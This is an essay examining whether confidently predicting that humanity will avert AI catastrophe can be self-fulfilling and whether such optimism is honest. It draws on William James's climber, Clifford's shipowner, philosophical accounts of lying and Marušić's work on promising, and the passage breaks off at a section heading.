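# Self-Fulfilling Optimism About Averting AI Catastrophe: Does It Work, and Is It Honest?

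## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, and many people in it think that harm could include the death of a large part of humanity. They disagree about how likely that is and how to talk about it in public. Some argue that if people believe humanity will avert an AI catastrophe, they will work for that outcome, fund it and cooperate to reach it, which makes it likelier. They think talk of certain doom has the opposite effect. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called the belief that doom is inevitable self-fulfilling. The idea is much older than AI, and its best-known earlier version is William James's example of a climber who must believe he can make a leap in order to make it.

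A convenient name for the argument is the self-fulfilling defense. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. A speaker states confidently in public that humanity will avert AI catastrophe, and hearers believe it.
2. Because they believe it, they put in more effort or money, or cooperate more readily with rivals.
3. The added effort, money and cooperation raise the chance of averting the catastrophe.
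4. So the statement partly makes itself true.
5. So making the statement is honest, or at least excusable, even for a speaker who privately thinks success unlikely.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about cause and effect, and any of them can fail. Listeners may not believe the speaker. They may believe the speaker but then relax, because they think the problem will be solved without their money. Or they may work harder on a problem with low tractability, meaning that effort can hardly change the outcome.

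Step 5 introduces ethics but conflates whether the speech does good with whether it is honest. Speech can do good and still be dishonest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of lying to the Gestapo about where a Jew is hiding, which most people would think justified even though it is a lie. Anyone who calls confident optimism "excusable" because of its benefits partly concedes that it is not honest.

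The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) pointed out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He had research in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for a speech, so it is easy to see why the benefits tempt people. However, a speech that made people careless and added 0.1% to the risk would lead to as many deaths in expectation.

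### What "catastrophe" means, and how likely people think it is

Estimates of the danger are credences, meaning how probable a person takes something to be, on a scale from 0 to 100%. People in the AI industry call their credence in the worst case p(doom), which Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, explains as the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, used a lower threshold. In it, AI experts estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That is a good working definition of AI catastrophe. Its possible causes include misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, and deliberate misuse by people.

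The median expert in that survey put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

Some people who work on the problem every day are far more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade. The technology journalist Franzen (2026) reports this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but does not share it, expecting any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value human survival. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" for disaster from misalignment within a single year, in a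 passage that Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Shlegeris's definition of disaster is broader than extinction, covering being dead or enslaved as well as being unable to live normally because of a major war or the release of biological weapons.

These numbers depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* summarizes the results of a panel of 272 experts, who counted as a catastrophe anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel judged 18 of 24 categories of risk more than 10% likely to produce a catastrophe within about five years. This survey and the one that gave the 1% figure mostly asked different questions, so the gap between their results need not mean that the experts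 contradict each other.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treats p(doom) as a made-up number, and Shendruk objects that no data support it. The complaint is fair, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, but it matters more to whether optimism does good than to whether it is honest. Whether optimism does good depends on the real chance of success and on how that chance responds to belief, and a poor estimate of either could mislead badly. A speaker can still honestly report a poorly founded credence, because honesty depends on what the speaker believes.

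Under most of these estimates, success is more likely than failure. An expert who accepts the 10% figure is reporting an opinion when they say that humanity will probably avoid catastrophe this century. Speakers need the self-fulfilling defense only if they think success is unlikely or express more certainty than they have.

### Claims that change their own chances

A self-fulfilling claim is one that becomes true, or more likely to be true, because people believe it. Audrey Tang (2026), formerly Taiwan's digital minister, gives an example. A business owner believes that AI will replace 80 percent of the workforce, restructures the company accordingly and ends up dismissing most of the employees. The forecast comes true, but only because the owner acted on it. The effect is strong here because the owner controls the outcome, whereas a member of the public who believes that AI will turn out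 well has very little control over whether it does.

A self-defeating claim becomes less likely to be true because people believe it. "Humanity will avert AI catastrophe" could be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on who hears it. Haggstrom (2024) notes in *On optimism and pessimism* that undue pessimism may lead researchers and the public to give up, while undue optimism may lead decision-makers to press ahead recklessly with unsafe technology.

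Haggstrom then separates optimism about whether humanity can solve alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, from optimism about whether it can decide collectively not to build a system that might wipe it out. Belief matters far more to the collective decision, because a company or country that expects its rivals to race has less reason to hold back, so expecting a race helps to cause one. Pessimism about alignment may discourage some researchers too, but Haggstrom thinks they would keep working on it because the question is both useful and fascinating. Haggstrom offers no data for this guess about their motives. The point about races is firmer, since each competitor's best choice does depend on what the others are likely to do. But the beliefs that matter in a race are the competitors', and a speech to the general public influences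 those only indirectly.

People can also avoid fatalism without predicting success. In *The Narrow Path*, a talk on the dangers of AI, Tristan Harris (2025) calls the belief that AI's present course is "inevitable" a self-fulfilling prophecy and contrasts it with the belief that changing course is "difficult", which leaves room to act. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance can sincerely say "difficult", but the self-fulfilling defense is meant to permit much more optimistic claims.

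### The response curve

Step 4 contains the word "partly", and a little arithmetic brings out how much depends on it. Let *b* be the probability of success that the public believes in. The response curve is the actual chance of success for each value of *b*. Suppose that the chance is 10% when nobody believes in success at all, and that belief adds a fifth of its own size:

actual chance = 10% + 0.2 × *b*

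These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real curve. A fixed point is a level of public belief that equals the actual chance once people have acted on that belief. Setting *b* = 10% + 0.2*b* gives 0.8*b* = 10%, so the only fixed point is *b* = 12.5%.

| Public belief in success | Actual chance of success | Error in the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 points too low |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | none |
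| 50% | 20% | 30 points too high |
| 90% | 28% | 62 points too high |
| 100% | 30% | 70 points too high |

Now a persuasive optimist raises the public's estimate of the chance of success from 12.5% to 90%. The actual chance more than doubles, to 28%. If success means the survival of most of humanity, that is an enormous benefit, and steps 1 to 3 of the defense have all held. But the public now thinks success is nearly certain when there is still a 72% chance of failure, so the optimist has not made the prediction true, or even probable.

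The gain may also be temporary. If people learn that the chance is really 28% and lower their belief to match, the chance falls to 15.6%. If they adjust again, it falls to about 13.1%, and further adjustments bring it back towards 12.5%. The benefit lasts only while the public overestimates the chance, unless the initial enthusiasm produced something lasting, such as completed research.

The defense of optimism is strongest when the curve has a different shape. Take an agreement between rivals that each will keep only if it expects the others to keep it. Suppose the agreement's chance of success is 10% when the rivals believe that chance is below one half, and 80% when they believe it is above. That curve has two fixed points, at 10% and 80%. A speaker who moves everyone from the lower to the higher has created an accurate belief, and could have explained the mechanism to the audience beforehand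 without weakening its effect. Haggstrom's distinction gives some reason to expect such curves in negotiations over AI and much less reason to expect them in alignment research.

### When confidence becomes a lie

An assertion is a statement that a speaker offers as true and invites the hearer to rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* sets out rival rules for when a person may make one: only when the statement is true, only when the speaker knows it, only when the speaker has justification for it, or only when the speaker believes it. A speaker who privately thinks the evidence points to failure but asserts that success will come breaks the last three. The assertion might still satisfy the first rule, because success might come, but philosophers who favor that rule tend to concede that an assertion that is true only by luck still seems improper.

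On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, reports that many philosophers now drop the intention to deceive and require a genuine assertion instead. Neither version requires the statement to be false. The usual example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes Gris is somewhere else, but Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true.

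So a good outcome would not make an insincere forecast honest in retrospect. But a defender of the optimist can fairly point out that Ibbieta's words had no influence on where Gris was hiding, whereas the optimist expects the forecast to change the outcome. The optimist is entitled to count that effect when deciding what to believe. With the two-level curve, a speaker who expects to persuade the audience has a credence of 80% in success and can predict it sincerely, but with the straight-line curve, even a speaker who expects to persuade everybody has a credence of only 28%.

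In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili's test for lying is whether the speaker is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. By this test, someone who tells a friend that there are cookies in the jar while having a credence of 25% that there are is lying, and so is an optimist who asserts something they think 28% likely. A rival test, which Marsili attributes to Krauss, is whether the speaker expects hearers who trust the statement to end up with a less accurate credence than they had before. The optimist is lying by this test too, because the public's credence was 12.5% before the speech, 15.5 points below the 28% that the speaker now thinks correct, and is 62 points above it afterward.

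The tests give different verdicts in milder cases. Krauss imagines a speaker who is 51% confident in a statement and, by asserting it, raises an undecided audience's confidence from 50% to 80%. By Marsili's test this speaker is not lying, because he or she thinks the statement slightly more likely true than false, but the audience still comes away overconfident. *Gradual Lies* (2026) defines the degree of lying in such speech as the difference between the strength of the assertion and the strength of the belief. Words like "definitely" strengthen an assertion, and "I think" weakens it. This definition fits the AI debate rather well, because a speaker who puts the chance of success at 80% and says that humanity will "definitely" be fine has not told an outright lie by Marsili's test but has still claimed more than he or she believes.

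None of this applies to hopeful sentences that are not forecasts, such as "We will do it" when it expresses a decision to try. Marsili also holds that there is always something to be said against lying, and more the surer the speaker is that the statement is false, but not that lying is always wrong all things considered. That leaves the "excusable" half of step 5 open. A defender who argues that the optimism is excusable gives up the claim that it is honest, and has to show that confident speech raises the chance of success by enough to justify misleading the people who trusted it.

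## William James's climber: believing in order to succeed

In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, an essay in an 1897 collection, the American philosopher and psychologist William James imagines a climber in the Alps whom bad luck has left with no escape but a terrible leap. The climber has never tried anything similar and so has no evidence of being able to do it. Hope and self-confidence would steady the climber's feet for a jump that might be impossible without them. Fear and mistrust would make the climber hesitate until, exhausted and trembling, they jumped and fell short. James writes, "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself," and adds that a climber who doubts will also be right, because the doubt will lead to a fatal fall.

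James concludes that the wise climber believes what they want to be true, since believing it is one of the conditions of its coming true. He limits this method to outcomes that depend partly on what the believer does, when doing it takes energy that requires faith in the result. Wishes cannot alter the movements of the stars or the facts of history, and James thinks that preference only clouds judgment on such matters.

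James also puts this in symbols, where *M* is the whole world apart from a person's reaction to it and *x* is that reaction. He argues that a small *x* can settle the character of the whole, as a feather can tip over an unstable mass. In the climber's case, the outcome depends almost entirely on *x*, because the mountain doesn't change and the rest is up to the climber. For a member of the public wondering how AI will turn out, *M* includes the AI companies, the governments and the difficulty of the technical problems, and *x* is tiny unless many people change their minds together.

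James tells the story again in *Is Life Worth Living?*, from the same collection, and adds that people are free to trust, at their own risk, anything that is not impossible and has some analogy in its favor. Near the end, he borrows a modest definition of faith from his friend William Salter, who says its essence is believing "that the possibility exists". Even a pessimist can have that much faith, but the climber in the first essay goes further and is sure of making the leap.

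### When a person may believe without evidence

James makes the general argument in *The Will to Believe* (1896), a lecture on religious faith. He calls a choice between two hypotheses a genuine option when it is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. It is forced if there is no way to avoid it. The choice between accepting a truth and going without it is forced, but the choice between going out with or without an umbrella is not, because one can stay at home. A choice is momentous if the stakes are high and the chance will probably not come again, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

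James holds that when the evidence cannot settle a genuine option, our "passional nature" (our hopes, fears and loyalties) may, and must, settle it. Leaving the question open is also a decision, and it carries the same risk of missing the truth. He also treats knowing the truth and avoiding error as separate duties. He compares people who avoid mistakes by believing nothing to soldiers whose general keeps them out of battle forever so that nobody gets wounded.

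For many people, whether humanity will avert AI catastrophe is a live and momentous question. It is less clearly a forced one, because a person can have a credence of 30% in success and still work hard for it, which is neither believing in success nor giving up. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, James ridicules the idea of an intellect swayed by numerical probability alone. But some of the people who work hardest on AI safety do give numerical probabilities, and pessimistic ones. The condition about evidence is a bigger obstacle for the optimist. Someone who privately thinks success unlikely has already decided the question on the evidence, at least for now, so this part of James's argument doesn't permit them to believe the opposite.

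James's second argument, however, is that "faith in a fact can help create the fact". People who assume that a new acquaintance likes them, and act accordingly, often make it true, whereas people who wait for proof may never get it. The philosopher Henry Jackman argues in *Was William James an Evidentialist?* that James intended two separate permissions, either of which is enough. So an optimist who cannot use the first might still use the second.

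### Clifford's shipowner

James was arguing against the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, whose essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) opens with a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and the owner wonders whether he should have it overhauled at great expense. He tells himself that it has come safely through many voyages, that Providence will protect the families aboard, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

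Clifford judges the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thinks the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. His general rule is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

A confident speaker on AI resembles the climber in claiming that belief improves the odds, whereas the shipowner's belief could do nothing for his ship's timbers. In most other respects the speaker is closer to the shipowner. Other people's lives are at stake, and if the speaker runs an AI company, so is the speaker's money. The shipowner's doubts were also useful, because only they might have made him pay for repairs, but he got rid of them. The climber's doubts are useless because he has nothing left to inspect or repair. Doubts about AI systems are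 still useful because people can test the systems, monitor them and delay their release.

The shipowner at least believes what he says, unlike the speaker in step 5 of the self-fulfilling defense. A speaker who felt uneasy about this might try to become sincere by dwelling on the encouraging evidence and avoiding the rest. But the shipowner acquired his belief the same way, and that is why Clifford judges him guilty.

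Clifford also worries about how comfortable beliefs affect other people. If I believe things because they are pleasant, my friends will learn to tell me pleasant things, and will cry "Peace" when there is no peace. Clifford has no data for this, but experts could easily learn that audiences prefer good news.

Clifford's rule is meant to hold "always, everywhere, and for anyone," so a single counterexample refutes it, as P. D. Magnus points out in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism* (2020). The climber looks like one. That is enough for James's argument against Clifford, but the optimist needs more, because a rule with one exception may still forbid what the optimist does. Clifford is also less strict about action than about belief. He says we often have a duty to act on probabilities that are too weak to justify belief, because acting is how we get better evidence. Clifford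 would therefore let the climber jump, as long as they don't first persuade themselves that they are bound to succeed.

### How confidence helps

Whether a climber like that would jump as well as James's depends on how confidence works. In a lecture, *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price calls a belief self-verifying if holding it makes it true or at least more probable. He begins with Vergil's line about the crew in a boat race who can do it because they think they can. Other examples are golfers who lose a match because they expect to, and people who will probably fall off a narrow plank across a river because they believe they will.

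Price insists that belief is never enough. A confident walker who turns to look at a passing falcon halfway across the plank falls into the water. For Price, overconfidence is the additional, false belief that being sure of success guarantees it. A student certain of a first-class degree stops going to lectures, and an influenza patient certain of recovery gets up too early and relapses. An optimist about AI could guard against overconfidence by saying that success depends on a great deal of work that nobody has done yet, which would also make the optimism more honest.

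Price suggests that confidence helps in two main ways. First, it replaces the thought "I cannot", which stops a person from trying at all. Second, it prevents the fear and shame that come from expecting to fail and that disable the body. The second effect matters a great deal to a climber on a ledge but less to a government negotiating a treaty. The first applies better to AI, since a donor who thinks AI safety is hopeless will not fund it. But the donor only has to think that success is possible and that money would help.

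Price then gives a reason to doubt that belief is what helps people succeed. People walking the plank who fix their minds on getting across often do so, to their own surprise, even without believing that they will. A learner on a bicycle who keeps asking "Am I going to run into her?" about an old lady in the road runs into her. Price thinks that people who keep thinking about defeat in wartime make it more likely, even if they reject the thought every time. This supports the complaint that talk of doom does harm. It also weakens the case for false confidence, because a speaker can direct people's attention to how humanity might succeed without telling them that it probably will. Both conclusions are tentative, because Price relies on everyday examples and not on experiments.

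### Is the belief its own evidence?

Evidentialism is the view that people should believe only what the evidence supports. In a 2018 chapter that Jackman quotes, Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse argue that the climber is no exception. If believing in the leap makes success more likely, and the climber knows this, then the belief is itself evidence that the leap will succeed. On this view, the climber does not go beyond the evidence or break Clifford's rule. The argument would help the optimist about AI, since a forecast that took its own effect into account would be well supported.

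Magnus has two replies. The first is about timing. Imagine that the climber's chance of survival is exactly equal to their credence that they will survive. Any credence the climber adopts will then be accurate, including certainty of surviving and certainty of dying. The climber cannot use evidence to decide which credence to adopt, because the relevant evidence does not exist until they have adopted one. They are therefore making a choice rather than responding to evidence.

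For the second reply Magnus adds a 10% chance that something like a gust of wind spoils the jump:

chance of survival = 0.9 × credence in survival

A climber who is certain of success now has a 90% chance, so their credence is 10 points too high. If they notice this and lower their credence to 90%, their chance falls to 81%. If they correct again, it falls to about 73%, and each further correction lowers it more. The only credence that matches the actual chance is zero, so a climber who insists on accuracy has to be certain of death, and will die. Magnus concludes that it is better to believe in success and probably live.

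James's climber is the best argument for overconfidence in the debate, because slightly overestimating his chances saves his life. The argument works because his success depends almost entirely on his belief. When belief adds much less to the chance of success, as in the straight-line example in the previous section, a confident public greatly overestimates its chances and still probably fails.

The reply about timing is also weaker against a public speaker than against a climber. Magnus accepts that the climber's confidence is evidence for an observer, and a speaker who expects to persuade an audience can likewise treat the audience's future belief as evidence. In the wind case, though, that evidence supports a forecast of 90%, not certainty.

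Jackman raises a different difficulty for Aikin and Talisse. For a belief to count as sufficient evidence for itself, it would have to make success highly likely, but James says only that it helps. The believer also needs evidence that the belief helps. Jackman says there may be such evidence for athletic feats, but James never offered any for religious faith, which was his main concern. The optimist about AI is in much the same position as James was on religion.

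### When the leap will probably fail

Jackman mentions in passing a case in which a person needs confidence to have any hope of success but will probably fail even with it. Suppose the climber's chance of making the jump is 2% with doubt and 20% with confidence. If staying on the ledge means freezing to death, the climber should jump, and as confidently as possible. But "I am going to make it" is still probably false, and a climber who could jump just as well while thinking "this is my best chance" would lose nothing by being accurate.

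Suppose that a rescue team has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and that a confident climber has a 20% chance of making the leap. The climber should wait. But a climber who has worked up a 90% credence in making the leap will compare 90% with 50% and jump. Confidence improves the climber's chance of making the leap, but it also makes the climber jump when waiting is safer. James avoids this problem by stipulating that there is no other way off the mountain.

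With AI, waiting for rescue would mean holding off on building the most powerful systems until people understand them better. If governments and companies can do that, exaggerated confidence that the systems will be safe is dangerous, because it removes the reason to wait. If they cannot, humanity is closer to the position of James's climber. Exaggerated confidence that the world will agree to wait could also do harm, by leading people to neglect the technical work they would need if the agreement collapsed.

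### Believing at will

All this assumes that people can decide to be confident, and James admits that they often cannot. Nobody can choose to believe that Abraham Lincoln is a myth, or that two one-dollar bills add up to a hundred dollars. James thinks the will has influence only among live hypotheses, and that much of this influence is indirect, through habit, hope and the opinions of the people around us. Aikin, in *Belief, Control, and Evidence*, finds it puzzling that people criticize one another for how they arrived at their beliefs when nobody seems to have direct control over whether they believe that the moon is round.

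Many critics have read James as defending wishful thinking, and his former student Dickinson Miller called the doctrine "the will to deceive". Koopman (2017) replies in *The Will, the Will to Believe, and William James* that these critics overlook James's psychology. For James, willing is an effort by which people reshape their own habits, and it begins with admitting that they often can't control the facts. On Koopman's reading, the climber's faith looks more like training oneself not to freeze than like accepting a falsehood. This makes the faith easier to defend but less useful to the optimist, because it supports giving people steadier habits, not a more hopeful forecast.

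People who cannot simply decide to believe that AI will turn out well can still believe it if a public speaker they regard as an expert tells them so. "Our faith is faith in some one else's faith," James remarks, and this is often reasonable, since few people can judge the technical arguments. The speaker's confidence is part of the audience's evidence, so a speaker who fakes it gives listeners false evidence.

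### From one climber to a public audience

Suppose a second climber on the ledge thinks the first has a 20% chance and shouts "You'll make it!" By Marsili's test this is a lie, but most people would forgive it, because the first climber has no other decision to make and would probably have agreed beforehand to hear it. But members of a public audience also vote, choose careers, give money and decide whether to support a slowdown, and for all of these they need to know how likely success is. Some would rather have the truth in any case, and the speaker can't ask them.

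Price gives a more encouraging example of one person's belief helping another. A headmaster believes that a boy named John can win a university scholarship and tells him so. John still does not believe it, but he agrees to sit the examination and, to his great surprise, wins. The headmaster was sincere, and he changed what John did without changing John's opinion of his chances. A headmaster who thought John would probably fail could still have told him truthfully that the examination was worth trying.

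The climber is also the only person who will die if the leap fails. James defends a right to believe "at our own risk", but a speaker who misjudges the effect of optimism puts everyone at risk, including people who never heard the speech. A footnote to *The Sentiment of Rationality* does give the optimist one reply. James grants there that Clifford's caution is worthwhile in the long run, as insurance is, but says that an individual has no long run and may therefore gamble. Humanity ordinarily has a long run, but a threat of extinction could take that away, leaving humanity, like the individual, with one attempt and no chance to learn from failure. That may justify trying something with poor odds, but it does not entitle one person to hide the odds from everyone else who is taking the gamble.

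The climber's success also depends on one person's effort, whereas averting an AI catastrophe depends on many people who have to rely on one another. James gives an example of this kind too, in which a few robbers loot a whole train of brave passengers. The robbers can count on one another, while each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone else stands up. If every passenger believed that the whole carriage would rise together, each of them would rise, and nobody would attempt to rob a train. James concludes that some facts cannot come about unless people first have faith that they will.

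The train is a better model than the climber for an agreement among AI companies or governments. But the belief that saves the passengers is about what the other passengers will do. A passenger who was confident only that the robbery would fail would have no reason to stand up, and might leave the others to deal with it. Similarly, believing that "our rivals will hold back if we do" can make restraint more likely, while believing that "AI catastrophe will be averted" gives nobody in particular a reason to act.

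Even if the passengers all rose, they could still lose the fight, and even a perfect agreement would leave technical problems unsolved. Public opinion cannot change whether a particular training method produces a system that pursues its developers' aims. James agrees with Clifford on such questions. He says that in dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth", and should suspend judgment until the evidence comes in. He makes an allowance for discovery, because researchers who do not care how an investigation turns out are no good at it. The best investigator is eager for one answer and just as nervous about being deceived. That description would suit an alignment researcher, who needs enough hope in a method to spend years on it and enough fear of being wrong to keep looking for ways it fails.

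## The promise one will probably break: honesty when confidence is low

A smoker promises their family that they will quit. They throw away their cigarettes and move a dinner reservation to the non-smoking section of the restaurant. But they have read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good, and they have no reason to think they are different. So when they say "I won't smoke anymore", they are confidently stating something that will probably turn out to be false. Most people still wouldn't call the smoker a liar, so perhaps an optimist who says "we will solve this" about AI while privately expecting failure isn't a liar either.

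In *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), the philosopher Berislav Marušić finds a dilemma in this case. If the smoker believes they will quit, they believe it against the evidence, but if they believe they will probably fail, they cannot sincerely tell their family that they won't smoke. A couple who know the divorce rate and vow to stay together for life have the same problem. Marušić concludes that a sincere promise requires at least as much belief as a sincere assertion, because "I promise to do it" and "I will do it, I promise" are the same promise, and anyone who makes it in the second form asserts that they will do it.

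In Marušić's view, someone who thinks a friend's train has a 66% chance of arriving on time cannot sincerely say outright that it will. This standard is stricter than Marsili's test for lying, under which a speaker with 66% confidence would not be lying.

### Deciding and forecasting

Marušić responds by distinguishing two ways of settling what one will do. One can forecast it from evidence, such as statistics or one's own past behavior, or decide it by considering what is worth doing. A person wondering whether they will go to the park this afternoon normally asks themselves whether they want to go, rather than reasoning that today is Wednesday and they go every Wednesday. In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), Marušić argues that when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. So the smoker can rationally believe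 "I will quit" because quitting is worth the effort, while the smoker's doctor, who has the same statistics, should expect a relapse.

The statistics still matter to the smoker. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić says that anyone who ignored their chances when making decisions would be stupid. The smoker should use the failure rate to judge how hard quitting will be, whether it is worth it and how much to prepare, but not to predict their own behavior.

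The argument then depends on what counts as "up to us". For Marušić, something is up to a person if the only way they can fail to do it is to stop trying. Quitting smoking is up to the smoker, who fails only by lighting another cigarette, but getting into Yale Law School isn't up to the applicant, who can do everything right and still lose the place to someone better.

Some projects depend partly on chance and partly on what the person decides to do. In the Marshall interview, Marušić imagines a runner who has an 80% chance of winning a place in a marathon through a lottery, and an 80% chance of running the race if they get one. A forecaster would multiply the two and give the runner a 64% chance of running. Marušić treats the two chances differently because the runner cannot decide to win the lottery. They can decide only to run if they get a place. But they cannot make that decision conditional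 on actually running, because running is what they are deciding.

This permission covers only confidence about one's own conduct, which is narrower than an optimist about AI would like. Marušić points out that it does not extend to belief in God, the belief James most wanted to defend, because God's existence is not up to us. The technical side of AI safety is not up to us either, since researchers could work on alignment for the rest of their lives and still not solve it.

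Marušić is also suspicious of people who promise only to try. "I promise to try to be faithful to you" sounds hollow, because only a person's own choices can prevent them from being faithful. In *What's wrong with promising to try?* (2017), Marušić says that such a promise hides a possible choice behind circumstances beyond our control. Promising to try to arrive by two o'clock is different, since the train may be late. The distinction counts against some modest-sounding promises about AI. If the head of an AI company says, "We will try not to release a system we can't control," they are treating their own decision as something outside their control. The honest wording is "we will not," because the company can choose not to release the system and "try" leaves room for an excuse.

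### Whether "I will" needs evidence

H. P. Grice discussed the same problem in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971). He imagines someone who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by that evening because the police are going to question him in the afternoon. His friend complains that he should have said he intends to go if he isn't in prison, or that he hopes to go. Grice thinks the friend is right. Intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and Grice holds that this belief needs evidence like any other. A speaker who says "we will solve this" while expecting failure likewise states an intention without disclosing his doubt.

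J. David Velleman gave a more permissive account in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989). Its starting point, according to *Free Will XV*, a page of Holton's lecture notes, is that an intention is a belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, shows how this could work with the example of Tamsin, who is torn between going to bed and staying up to read. Velleman thinks people want to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, which gives them an extra motive to do what they expect to do. That motive may be enough to make Tamsin do whichever of the two she believes she will do. She can adopt either belief without risk of error, whatever the evidence suggests she will choose. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom.

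He extends the idea to statements about other people. A doctor who predicts where a nurse will take a patient will be right whichever place they name, because the nurse will do as the doctor says. The optimist seems to need the same thing, a forecast about other people that comes true because somebody made it. But the freedom to choose what to predict depends on knowing that the prediction would come true. If someone had glued Tamsin to her armchair, she would not be free to believe that she was about to go to bed. Marušić also quotes Velleman as saying that nobody may make a promise unless, once they have made it, they will have grounds for expecting to keep it. That would rule out both the smoker's promise and the optimist's.

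Fernandes thinks even Tamsin's freedom is exaggerated. As with Magnus's climber, the evidence for her belief exists only once she has formed it, so it cannot justify her in forming it. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, argues that when a belief is self-fulfilling, people ought to believe whatever would be best if true. But Antill reserves the term for beliefs that are sufficient to make themselves true, not those that only improve the odds, as a patient's belief in recovery may do. Confidence about AI is like the patient's belief, because the people who would have to make it true often ignore the optimist and are sometimes unable to act.

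Some philosophers think Marušić is too lenient even about smoking. In their reply, *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) argue that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically promise to try instead of promising to act. Other people rely on promises. For example, a partner with asthma might move back in because the smoker has promised to quit, and would have wanted to know how likely the smoker was to fail.

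Marušić has two replies to this kind of objection. The first is that the objection would rule out too many of the promises people care about most, such as promises to look after their parents in old age. The second is that a promise to try is either empty or just as hard to keep. If "trying to quit" allows a cigarette whenever the smoker really wants one, the promise is worth very little, and if it doesn't, the smoker will probably fail at trying too. This second reply is convincing about smoking, where someone who never stops trying succeeds, but much less so about anything that other people or bad luck can prevent. The two sides hardly disagree about AI, though, because even Marušić would not let a speaker promise an outcome that is not up to them.

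### Who "we" are

The smoker says "I", but the optimist says "we", which could mean the speaker's research team or company, the AI industry, the world's governments, or humanity. For the smaller groups, "we will" can be honest. The head of a company can say "we will publish our test results before we release the system" because they have the authority to order it, much as the doctor can count on the nurse. Nobody has that authority over humanity. "We" also includes the listeners, who hear a stranger announce a decision they have not made.

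It also matters which part of the problem the speaker means by "this". An agreement not to build dangerous systems is up to companies and governments jointly, since they could keep it if they all kept trying. But any one of them can wreck it, so it is not up to any one speaker. Marušić allows people to set some possibilities aside. A bride can promise to spend her life with her husband even though he might leave her, because everyone at the wedding understands that she is setting that possibility aside. Negotiators who have already exchanged commitments might say "we will hold off" with a similar understanding. A public audience has not agreed to ignore the possibility that a rival company or country will cheat, and may have come to the speech to find out how likely that is.

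An audience can hear "We will solve this" as a forecast of how the speaker expects things to turn out or as a statement of what the speaker has resolved to do. Listeners show which they heard by what they ask next. "How do you know?" is the natural response to a forecast, and "What are you going to do?" is the natural response to a statement of resolve. A speaker can be honest under either reading, but it is unfair to encourage investors and voters to hear a forecast and then tell critics that it was only a statement of resolve.

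Marušić's examples suggest a way to tell whether an optimist is expressing resolve or relying on the audience to hear a forecast. "I will do it, and I probably won't" is incoherent, but "I intend to do it, but I will probably fail" makes sense. So if adding "but we will probably fail" would ruin the effect of the optimist's speech, the speech relied on a forecast; otherwise it expressed resolve.

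Marušić uses the example of a dinner party to explain why a working assumption is not enough. A host thinks that a friend, Caitlin, probably won't come, but sets a place for her and cooks enough food in case she does. This is sensible, but the host cannot sincerely tell their young son, who adores Caitlin, that she will be there. Similarly, an alignment researcher may plan the next five years on the assumption that a method will work, because the plan would be useless otherwise. That doesn't entitle the researcher to tell a parliamentary committee that the method will work.

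Resolve becomes more credible when the speaker has something to lose by abandoning it. Marušić has heard that Charles de Gaulle announced on television that he was giving up smoking, and remarks that this might have been a special incentive to succeed. If so, the incentive came from de Gaulle's fear of looking foolish and did not depend on what viewers thought of his chances. An AI executive who names an action and a date takes a similar risk. "We will solve this" names no action or date, so nobody can catch the speaker breaking the promise. Other speakers have the power to do what they promise, as Mario Draghi did when he pledged in 2012 to preserve the euro.

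Finally, hearers differ in how far they should take a promise on trust. Marušić says in the Marshall interview that someone who receives a promise normally takes the promiser at their word and does not treat the promise as one more piece of evidence. But the wedding photographer should go by the divorce rate. Most people listening to a speech about AI know the speaker about as well as the photographer knows the couple, but they have as much to lose as the couple does.

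### A speaker who can raise the odds

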